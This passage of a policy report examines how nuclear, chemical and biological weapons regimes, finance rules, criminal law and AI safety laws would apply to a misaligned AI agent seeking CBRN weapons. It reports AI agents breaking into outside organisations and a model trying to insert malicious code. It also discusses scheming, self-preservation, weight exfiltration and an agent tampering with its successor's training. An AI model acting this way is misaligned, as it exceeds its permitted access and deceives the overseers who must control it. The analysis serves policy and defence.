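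The break-in at Hugging Face shows how attribution can work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an autonomous agent in its systems. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly named the models responsible. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days. Attribution would probably have taken longer if the developer had been unknown or had refused to help. The think tank adds that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defences. Other victims might not have noticed the agent.

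Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had reached the internet. These runs had led to unauthorised access at three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so a developer can hold the evidence for months before anybody looks for it. Developers can also monitor models as they run, but researchers do not yet consider any of these methods fully reliable.

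Mistaking the source of an attack could be dangerous in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with about 50 participants, including current and former American officials. The participants played the president's national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

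Before they knew the source, participants wanted responses that were incompatible with each other:

- If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

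They therefore valued fast attribution highly, and thought the government might need help from AI companies to achieve it. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached.

The exercise is evidence of how officials and analysts might reason, not of how likely such an attack is, since the designers chose the scenario. Its lesson about attribution seems to apply to weapons too. If officials discovered a secret attempt to buy dangerous materials, they might pressure a state, arrest the members of a group or ask a developer to withdraw a model, depending on whom they blamed. Whoever was responsible, they would be right to stop the delivery and secure the materials.

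RAND has also run exercises on biological threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026), a companion report, describes ten exercises with 119 participants. The scenarios covered the misuse of AI models and the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Neither scenario involves a misaligned agent trying to acquire a weapon for itself.

### Levels of warning

Intelligence agencies often prepare for surprise attacks by deciding in advance which signs would worry them and watching for those signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI. It distinguishes indicators (behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours). Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual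 drift in a model's behaviour. The paper also uses a scale with five levels above a baseline.

| Level | Name | What analysts would see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
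| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls and corrections that no longer work, with harm on a large scale |

Verma told IST in an interview that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that warnings may come too late, because loss of control could happen in a way nobody foresaw, systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and AI can act faster than people can respond.

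In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2, which is debatable under the institute's own criteria. Two indicators in the same system can be enough for Level 3, and the institute found three in the case where a Claude model tried to get malicious code into a software project. Analysts who read the criteria differently could therefore issue different warnings about the same event.

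A more serious gap for proliferation is that the scale's lower levels depend mainly on how common the incidents are and how many indicators they combine, not on what the agent was trying to get. A single attempt by one agent to buy materials for a weapon could count as an isolated incident at Level 2, the same level as the hacking incidents. Officials would need a separate rule that any credible sign of interest in CBRN weapons triggers an immediate response.

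No such rule appears to exist for loss of control in general. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. It also found that detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. The warning scale has since offered one set of thresholds, but it is not binding. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued in December that detection still lagged behind what AI systems can do.

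Better data would not help much if nobody combined it. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefence observes that the signs of danger are often visible, but that nobody assembles them into a picture convincing enough to prompt action. The Japanese police had this problem with Aum, when several forces each held part of the evidence. With an AI agent, the evidence might be spread among a developer, a cloud company, a bank and a supplier, none of which would ordinarily consider itself part of a weapons investigation.

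Somani and colleagues recommend agreed criteria for detection, better tracking of computing resources, and safe ways for developers' employees to report concerns. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents. Employee reporting may be especially valuable because an AI agent has no inner circle whose members might defect, and the people who built and tested the model may be the first to see that something is wrong.

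## Which treaties, laws and monitoring regimes would still apply

Treaties or laws require many of the controls that could keep a weapon from an AI agent. The weapons treaties bind states, and states bind the people and companies within their reach. An AI agent pursuing its own aims is neither a state nor, so far, a legal person, but much of the daily work under these treaties would still apply. That work consists of counting and inspecting items, which can reveal that something is missing whether a person or an AI agent took it.

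### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as having nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. Those other members must accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material in peaceful use is not diverted to weapons. Each state keeps the accounts, and the agency verifies them with its own measurements, seals and cameras.

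The basic calculation is a material balance:

Unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a storage site starts the year with 500 units of material, receives 40 and ships 30, inspectors should find 510. If they find 508, someone has to explain the missing two. Measurements are never exact, so small gaps are normal, and inspectors use statistics to decide which gaps are too large to be measurement errors. The calculation doesn't depend on who removed the material or why.

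The same is true of sampling. Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed items, someone has altered 10 of them, and inspectors check 100 at random. Their chance of finding at least one altered item is:

P = 1 − C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 65%

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that miss all ten altered items. The table shows how the chance of finding at least one altered item grows with sample size.

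| Items checked out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 altered items |
|---|---|
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 300 | 97% |

If inspectors draw a fresh sample of 100 every three months and the items stay altered, they have a 98.6% chance of finding one within a year. These figures assume that nobody can predict or influence which items are chosen, and that inspectors recognise any altered item they check. The chance of detection therefore depends on how good the alteration is, regardless of who made it. If inspectors missed one altered item in ten, for example, the 65% chance from a single sample would fall to about 61%.

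A 65% chance of detection may deter a government that fears sanctions or an attack. An escaped AI agent is harder to punish, so inspections are useful against it mainly because they alert people in time to act.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The agency does not have to identify a culprit. A government whose own AI system had moved the material would therefore be in the same position as one whose officials had done it, and could not excuse the shortfall by saying that nobody ordered it.

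The system has large gaps unrelated to AI. It does not cover the military stocks of nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. As with nuclear material, this comparison can reveal a discrepancy whether a person or an AI system caused it. But inspectors visit only a fraction of the world's chemical plants each year, and undeclared sites are much harder to check. A member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first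 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a weapon depends partly on intent, whereas nuclear accounting does not. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. If an AI agent hired a firm that believed it was doing ordinary industrial work, every human involved would have a lawful intention, and it is unclear whether the agent's own aim would count as an intention. The condition on type and quantity would still apply, and inspectors can assess it without knowing anyone's intentions.

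Each member must also forbid "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Natural persons are human beings and legal persons are organisations such as companies, so an AI agent is neither. However, a separate clause requires members not to permit any prohibited activity in a place under their control, whoever or whatever carries it out.

The OPCW has already investigated a non-state actor. In 2024 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State had carried out a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. They relied largely on evidence from the attack itself, such as munitions, samples and witness accounts. An attack planned by an AI agent would leave similar evidence, but it might lead investigators only to the people who carried out the attack.

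The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members are supposed to exchange declarations each year, but many do not submit them. Members can also complain to the Security Council if they suspect a breach. Even with inspectors, counting stocks would help less than it does with nuclear material, because organisms multiply.

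The Biological Weapons Convention is worded broadly. Members have to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons on their territory, or anywhere under their jurisdiction or control. This duty applies whoever the work is for, so it covers weapons work done for an AI as fully as work done for a cult. Members also promise not to transfer such weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", a phrase that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses for transfers by its five nuclear-weapon states. However, nobody routinely checks whether members keep these promises.

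### Resolution 1540 and the word "entity"

The treaties were written mainly with states in mind. After the exposure of the Khan network and the attacks of September 2001, governments wanted binding rules on everyone else. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* supplies them. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all states, including those that have joined none of the treaties. A legal briefing from Chatham House counts three major obligations:

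- States may not give any support to non-State actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.
- They have to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-State actor to make, acquire, possess or use such weapons. The laws also have to cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
- They have to control the materials, through accounting, physical protection, border checks, and rules on exports and end users.

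The resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It was drafted in 2004 without AI agents in mind and does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether "entity" includes them.

In ordinary English, the word "entity" in Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor could include an AI system. The Security Council also wrote that it wanted to prevent proliferation "in all its aspects", which supports a broad reading. But the preamble gives as examples the groups and people on the UN's terrorism lists, and UN sanctions lists use "entity" for organisations. The duty to prohibit certain acts by non-State actors also presupposes that those actors can have legal duties. A government that had to choose today therefore seems more likely to adopt the narrower reading, which covers only people and organisations. The definition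 applies only to this resolution, so the Council could widen it without changing any other law.

Whether an AI agent counts as a "non-State actor" matters most for the first obligation. If a government knowingly let an escaped agent that was seeking weapons use its data centres, it could argue that it was not supporting a non-State actor. It might still be violating the weapons treaties, but not every state has joined them. The bans under the second obligation cover individuals, so they apply directly to anyone who builds or handles a weapon for an AI agent. The third obligation concerns materials and binds states however an AI agent is classified.

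An AI agent embedded in a government ministry may count as part of the state. Under the general rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its official bodies do, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. Those rules were written for people, but a ministry's software is probably best treated as one of its tools. If so, a government could not avoid responsibility for a weapons purchase by saying that its logistics system had acted alone.

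### Rules on money

Resolution 1540 also requires states to outlaw the financing of proliferation and to control funds and services for exports that would contribute to it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets more detailed standards as part of its rules against money laundering and illicit finance, which more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow. Governments turn these standards into national law, and banks and other financial firms carry out most of what those laws require.

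Some controls apply only to named targets. Banks must freeze the assets of people and organisations that the Security Council has listed for their part in weapons programmes, chiefly those linked to North Korea and Iran. These controls would not work against an AI agent that nobody had identified. If investigators identified one, a government could list the companies and accounts it used, which would be more useful than listing the agent itself.

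Other checks depend on who the customer is. A bank has to identify the beneficial owner, which FATF defines as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. The assumption is that every chain of companies ends with a human being. If the bank can't find such a person, it has to identify a senior manager instead. That gives investigators somebody to question, but the manager of a company working for an AI agent might know no more about the agent's purpose than the bank does.

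Banks also look for transactions that make no sense, such as a small trading firm suddenly paying for specialised equipment. These checks would work much the same on an AI agent as on a human customer, and they are probably more promising against an agent than ownership rules, although most alarms would be false.

### Whether an AI system can commit a crime

Criminal statutes apply to persons. The American law on biological weapons, for example, begins with "whoever knowingly", and by default "whoever" in a US statute includes companies and associations as well as individuals. The American law on chemical weapons lists the persons it covers, ending with any "other entity located in the United States". Courts usually read a general word at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, so "entity" probably refers to organisations. VCDNP's *AI Nuclear Security and the International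 Legal Framework* (2025) includes the UN convention on nuclear terrorism among the primary UN instruments on nuclear security, and that convention also applies to "any person" who commits the acts it lists.

No legal system appears to have made an AI system a legal person. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the law deals with AI systems by tracing everything they do back to legal persons, and ultimately to humans. The paper adds that applying the law directly to AI systems would be difficult because they have no body to imprison and no feelings that a court could rely on to make a punishment hurt.

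*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds little doubt that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and expects that other states would probably recognise it. Law reformers have already proposed a similar step for driverless cars, whose behaviour may be unpredictable to both the manufacturer and the person in the driver's seat. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow something close to this, because a company's operating agreement could give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. The AI system would then direct a company, which is a legal person. This would make the law easier to apply, since a company is plainly an "entity" under Resolution 1540, and a court can fine it, freeze its assets or dissolve it.

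Current law applies to an AI principal's human helpers who know what they are doing. Someone who knowingly makes or holds a biological weapon is guilty regardless of who asked for it. The law is less clear about more distant helpers. The American statute also covers anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization", but an AI agent is neither. Accomplice laws generally require that somebody else committed a crime, and conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. A prosecutor would have an easy case against a technician who made the weapon, but perhaps a harder one against a donor who knew that the only other party was a machine.

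If none of the helpers understood the work, a court might have nobody to convict, though the police could still seize the materials.

### Who answers for the AI system

Lawyers faced a milder version of this problem after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the main American computer crime law when the intruder was an autonomous agent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, this law ordinarily forbids such conduct, but no individual operator directed it. The firm also sees a possible gap in British law, because the relevant statute dates from 1990 and it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause harm online should be an offence.

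eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil on the contrast with a human employee. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company would have been liable for the employee's conduct, but American law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. A victim would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that this could become easier as incidents accumulate, because companies will find it harder to say that they could not have foreseen the next one. Hugging Face's chief executive said that his company would not take legal action, so this case is unlikely to produce a ruling.

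The deployer and the host state, as well as the developer, might have to answer for an AI system that sought a weapon. For an embedded agent, the deployer is the obvious choice. A chemical company licensed to hold a sensitive material is responsible for what happens to that material, and regulators can withdraw the licence without deciding whether an employee or a machine was at fault. The risk of losing the licence gives the company a strong incentive to supervise the agent before anyone is hurt.

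An escaped agent has no deployer. Its developer may be easy to identify, but if the developer had published the model's weights, somebody else might have altered the model and released it. That person would be the best one to prosecute, if investigators could find them. The host state, where the agent's computers are located, generally has a duty under international law to take reasonable care that its territory is not used to harm others, but this duty depends on what the state knew and could have done. An agent that runs in several countries would have several host states, and each could argue that another was better placed to act.

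Civil liability is also poorly suited to weapons of mass destruction, because it compensates victims only after the harm, and the damages from a successful attack could exceed what any developer is able to pay. It may make companies more careful, but it can't replace controls on materials.

### The state laws in California and New York

Laws written for AI avoid the question of personhood by regulating the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

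The statute's text, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve at least one of these:

- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
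- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The middle item avoids the personhood problem by classifying an act as the law would if a person had done it, so nobody has to decide whether an AI system can commit murder.

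A misaligned proliferator fits this definition somewhat awkwardly. "Assistance" suggests that the model is helping a human, whereas an AI principal would be creating the weapon for itself, although it would presumably be assisting its own intermediaries. The list of crimes includes murder and extortion but not making or possessing a weapon. An escaped agent falls under the third item. An embedded agent that used only the access its institution had given it might not clearly fall under any item until it threatened or killed somebody. A developer assessing its risks in good faith would probably still include such a case, because the eventual harm would be murder.

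The reporting rules leave a wider gap. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI system that tried to buy materials for a weapon and failed would therefore trigger a report only if it had also deceived its developer. If it had deceived only the ministry or company that deployed it, the text would not clearly apply.

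New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so it has the same gaps. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a "person" as an individual, a firm or some other non-governmental group of persons, and an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". The Act places duties only on persons, so an AI model has none.

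The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but gives victims no new right to sue. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might try to present its model's unexpected behaviour as such a factor. This would be a weak defence to a charge of late reporting, but it shows how easily all the humans involved could escape responsibility.

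New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers could register from 10 November. The attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

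AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, but transparency rules have an uncertain future in the United States. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

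### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms arising from those models' capabilities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how a company can show that it complies. Companies can choose not to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed.

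The code lists CBRN weapons and loss of control as separate entries among the four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider. The CBRN entry covers models that enable attacks or accidents, for instance by helping malicious actors. The loss-of-control entry covers humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but not what the model might then try to get. An AI system that seeks a weapon belongs under both. The code allows for overlap between types of risk, so a company could study the two together, but it could also assign them to different teams and never study the combination.

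In other respects the code comes closer than the American laws to treating an AI system as an actor. It defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and gives the example of a model that copies itself out of secure storage. This extends the insider model from nuclear security to include AI, though the protected asset is the model's own weights rather than weapons material. The code also tells companies to look for tendencies such as power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means disregard for duties that the law would impose on a person in a similar position. California's lawmakers also used a hypothetical human as the point of comparison.

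The code still describes outside attackers in more traditional terms. It treats a non-state threat as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An escaped agent with many copies could match ten professionals in skill but otherwise hardly fit the description.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights to an outside system. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death.

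Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model and access to it, require companies to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn. Withdrawal would not affect a copy that had already escaped. The Commission's capacity is also limited. Soares reports that in July its AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

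| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for reports | Escape that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The same as in California |
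| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the duties behind it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reportable within 5 days if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach |

### Monitoring computing power

Comparing AI chips with enriched uranium suggests one more regime, the monitoring of computing power. The Federation of American Scientists associates giving priority to such monitoring with the view that AI systems may become increasingly autonomous. No treaty requires states to account for AI chips. Existing controls consist of American export restrictions on advanced chips and laws that use the amount of computing power to decide which models to regulate.

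Those thresholds apply to training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York draw the line at 10²⁶. Running a finished model takes far less. As a rough rule, producing one token takes two operations for each weight that the model uses. An agent that produced five million tokens a day with a model using 100 billion weights would need about 10¹⁸ operations a day:

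2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁸

At that rate, reaching California's threshold would take about 270,000 years. Even a thousand copies working together would need about 270 years. The thresholds serve their purpose of identifying companies that build powerful models, but they don't help find an agent that is already running.

Counting chips would help more, and the sampling calculation for sealed items applies equally well to chips in a warehouse. If 10 of 1,000 recorded chips were missing, a random check of 100 would again reveal the loss about 65% of the time. But unlike nuclear material diverted to a weapon, which is missing from the store, a chip running a rogue agent can stay in its rack, and an inspector would count it as present. To notice the agent, the data centre's operator would have to know who the customer was or what the chip was doing.

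Operators have some of this information in their billing records and logs. Closer inspection of what customers run would reveal more, but it would also expose trade secrets and private data, and most customers have done nothing to justify it. Monitoring computing power is therefore likely to be most useful after a warning from another source, when investigators know which model or account to look for and need an operator to shut it down.

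### How each regime applies to an AI principal

The table shows which parts of each regime would work unchanged against an AI principal, which would work through a human or a firm, and which would not apply.

| Regime | Applies unchanged | Applies through a human or firm | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Material balances, seals and random checks | Operators keep the records, and the state has to explain a shortfall | Military stocks and states outside the NPT |
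| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection of declared plants, and tests of type and quantity | National bans on people and companies | Bans on "natural and legal persons", as applied to the AI itself |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The state's duty to prevent weapons work | National criminal laws | Routine inspection, which does not exist for any actor |
| Resolution 1540 | Accounting, physical protection and border controls | Bans on making, assisting and financing, and checks on end users | The term "non-State actor", on the narrower reading |
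| Proliferation finance rules | Checks for unusual transactions | Checks on customers and beneficial owners | Sanctions lists, until investigators identify a company or account |
| Criminal statutes | Nothing | Prosecution of helpers who know what they are doing | The AI itself, and helpers who do not understand the work |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing | Duties of large developers to assess risks and report incidents | Most failed attempts that injure nobody |
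| EU AI Act and code of practice | Nothing | Duties of providers, including protection against AI insiders | Escaped copies that no provider controls |
| Monitoring of computing power | Counts of chips | Customer records and logs at data centres | Training thresholds, once a model is already running |

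## Three ways to change the threat frameworks

Treaties and laws leave much of the work of anticipating a misaligned AI proliferator to risk analysts and AI companies. Most of the frameworks these analysts and companies use treat CBRN weapons as a human misuse problem and treat loss of control as a misalignment problem. An AI system that sought a CBRN weapon for its own ends would fall into both categories, but few frameworks connect them.

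### How current frameworks divide the risk

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions. CBRN risk and sudden loss of control, in which one very capable AI system takes over, have the same values on five. On the other two, Chin codes CBRN risk as intentional and caused by humans, and sudden loss of control as caused by AI, with or without intent.

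Yet in Chin's example of sudden loss of control, which comes from a work of fiction, the AI system uses biological weapons. These weapons therefore appear under both headings, but with different countermeasures. Chin's measures against a human attacker include some that would make a pandemic less likely or less severe. The measures against the AI system are mostly ways to halt development in time, although preparing for a pandemic would help whether a human or an AI system started it.

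Chin codes the cause of cyberattacks as either humans or AI, because an attack can take place entirely on computers. Chin labels the cause of CBRN risk "humans", probably because people have to do the physical work, but those people need not be the principal.

AI companies make a similar division. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) said that Anthropic's main safety policy had so far come into force primarily to address serious misuse by humans. The policy had separate commitments on misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a threat model for misalignment and a separate threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical capabilities separately from AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 put CBRN weapons under misuse and covered misalignment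 separately.

Separate headings would matter less if the companies also tested for combinations of capabilities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that company thresholds usually cover one capability at a time. A misaligned proliferator would need both knowledge relevant to weapons and the ability to work unsupervised for a long time. A model could stay below the threshold for each and still be dangerous, just as a driver who is a little tired and a little drunk may be unsafe without breaking either rule.

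*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, most described open research problems instead of safeguards. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests. But such frameworks are likely to miss a risk that falls between two predefined categories.

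Analysts could keep the human models, add AI systems to the list of actors, or start from what needs protection, regardless of who the actor is.

### Keeping the human models

The most conservative option keeps the existing models of states, terrorists, supplier networks and insiders, and treats AI as increasing each actor's capabilities. For example, an analyst would raise the estimate of what a terrorist group could do with AI, but would still begin with the group's motives.

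There is a good case for keeping the existing models of human actors and treating AI as a tool those actors use. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that, across all types of actor, AI primarily functions as a "capability multiplier" for existing tools of coercion. Every known weapons programme has had a human principal, and an AI principal would still need human intermediaries, whom the existing models describe fairly well. Governments already have laws, budgets and trained staff for human threats, and this approach would let them avoid the dispute over whether an AI system can intend anything.

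Models of human proliferators can even account for some of AI's influence on decisions. The Federation of American Scientists notes that people increasingly make decisions using systems that affect which options seem urgent or justified. A model of a state could, for example, allow for a leader whose AI-written briefings exaggerate a rival's weapons programme.

But the approach fails when no person wants the weapon. If threat is intent multiplied by capability, and the analyst counts only human intent, the calculated threat is zero however capable the AI system is. The safeguards Chin recommends for intentional risks, such as checking customers and detecting malicious use, have the same limitation. They work by finding a person with a bad purpose, and the staff who use an embedded agent may not have one.

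Analysts could change the model to look for a negligent human, such as a developer who skipped a test, instead of a malicious one. That would often identify the right person to hold responsible, but it wouldn't help analysts work out what the agent might do next.

### Adding AI to the list of actors

A more ambitious option is to give misaligned AI its own entry beside the human actors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) do this in *AI Integrity* for attacks that secretly alter AI systems. They profile four threat actors: nation states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. In their example, the misaligned agent tampers with its successor's training so that the new model will share its goals.

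Their profile of a misaligned AI is closest to that of an insider:

| | Insider | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Ideology, foreign recruitment or a personal grievance | Goals that emerged from training |
| Technical capability | High | Varies with the model |
| Constraints | The person's own access and expertise | The deployment environment |
| Access | Direct access to training systems and data | Direct access to training systems and data |
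| Consequences if caught | Criminal prosecution | Retraining, modification or decommissioning |

A profile like this makes analysts ask questions they would otherwise skip. If a planning exercise has a row for misaligned AI, somebody has to fill in what the AI can reach and what would happen to it if people caught it. The comparison also suggests which defences carry over. Because the insider and the AI have the same access, requiring two people to approve a change could stop either, but the threat of prosecution would deter only the insider.

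The entry is much less informative about capability and constraints, where it amounts to saying that everything depends on the model and where it runs. That is accurate, but it means "misaligned AI" is not one kind of actor in the way that a terrorist group is. A logistics system at a ministry and an escaped agent selling its services online have little in common. Banerjee and Aarne judge nation states the most likely attackers and call insiders and terrorists moderately likely, but give misaligned AI no comparable rating. They say only that models in early 2026 probably lacked the necessary abilities and might gain them in the near future.

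Analysts may also mistake a fault for an adversary. Bollinger and colleagues cite a CIA manual on how analysts notice what they expect to see and dismiss evidence that doesn't fit. A team with a profile of a scheming AI may read a software error as concealment. The manual's remedies, such as listing key assumptions and testing rival explanations against the evidence, would help.

A person could also deliberately give an AI system its misaligned aims. Banerjee and Aarne warn of "secret loyalties", in which an attacker trains a model to serve the attacker's interests without further instructions. The model would look like an autonomous actor but would be serving a person, so an analyst would need profiles of both.

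### Starting from what needs protection

*The Loss of Control Playbook* largely sets aside the question of what an AI system wants. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, what smaller skills make up each capability, and how much of it is too much. Policymakers who waited for agreement would have nothing to act on. The playbook therefore concentrates on three things that people outside the model can decide:

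- Deployment context is the system's task together with the place where it works. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that selects targets for the same army.
- Affordances are the tools and resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account, internet access or the ability to open cloud accounts.
- Permissions are the actions that people authorise the system to take with those tools. A system may be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post on it.

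For each affordance, the institution asks whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. It then grants the fewest permissions the system needs to do its job. Stix and colleagues want extra care in "high-stakes" settings, including military uses, critical infrastructure and AI research, where a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread before people have time to react. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

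This approach suits weapons controls because many already begin with the thing to be protected. A stock count and a check on a DNA sequence work the same way whoever is responsible. Suppliers check whether an order is safe to fill, and the playbook adds a check by the institution on whether its AI agent needs to be able to place orders. The approach also covers failures that involve no misalignment, since Stix and colleagues stress that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction.

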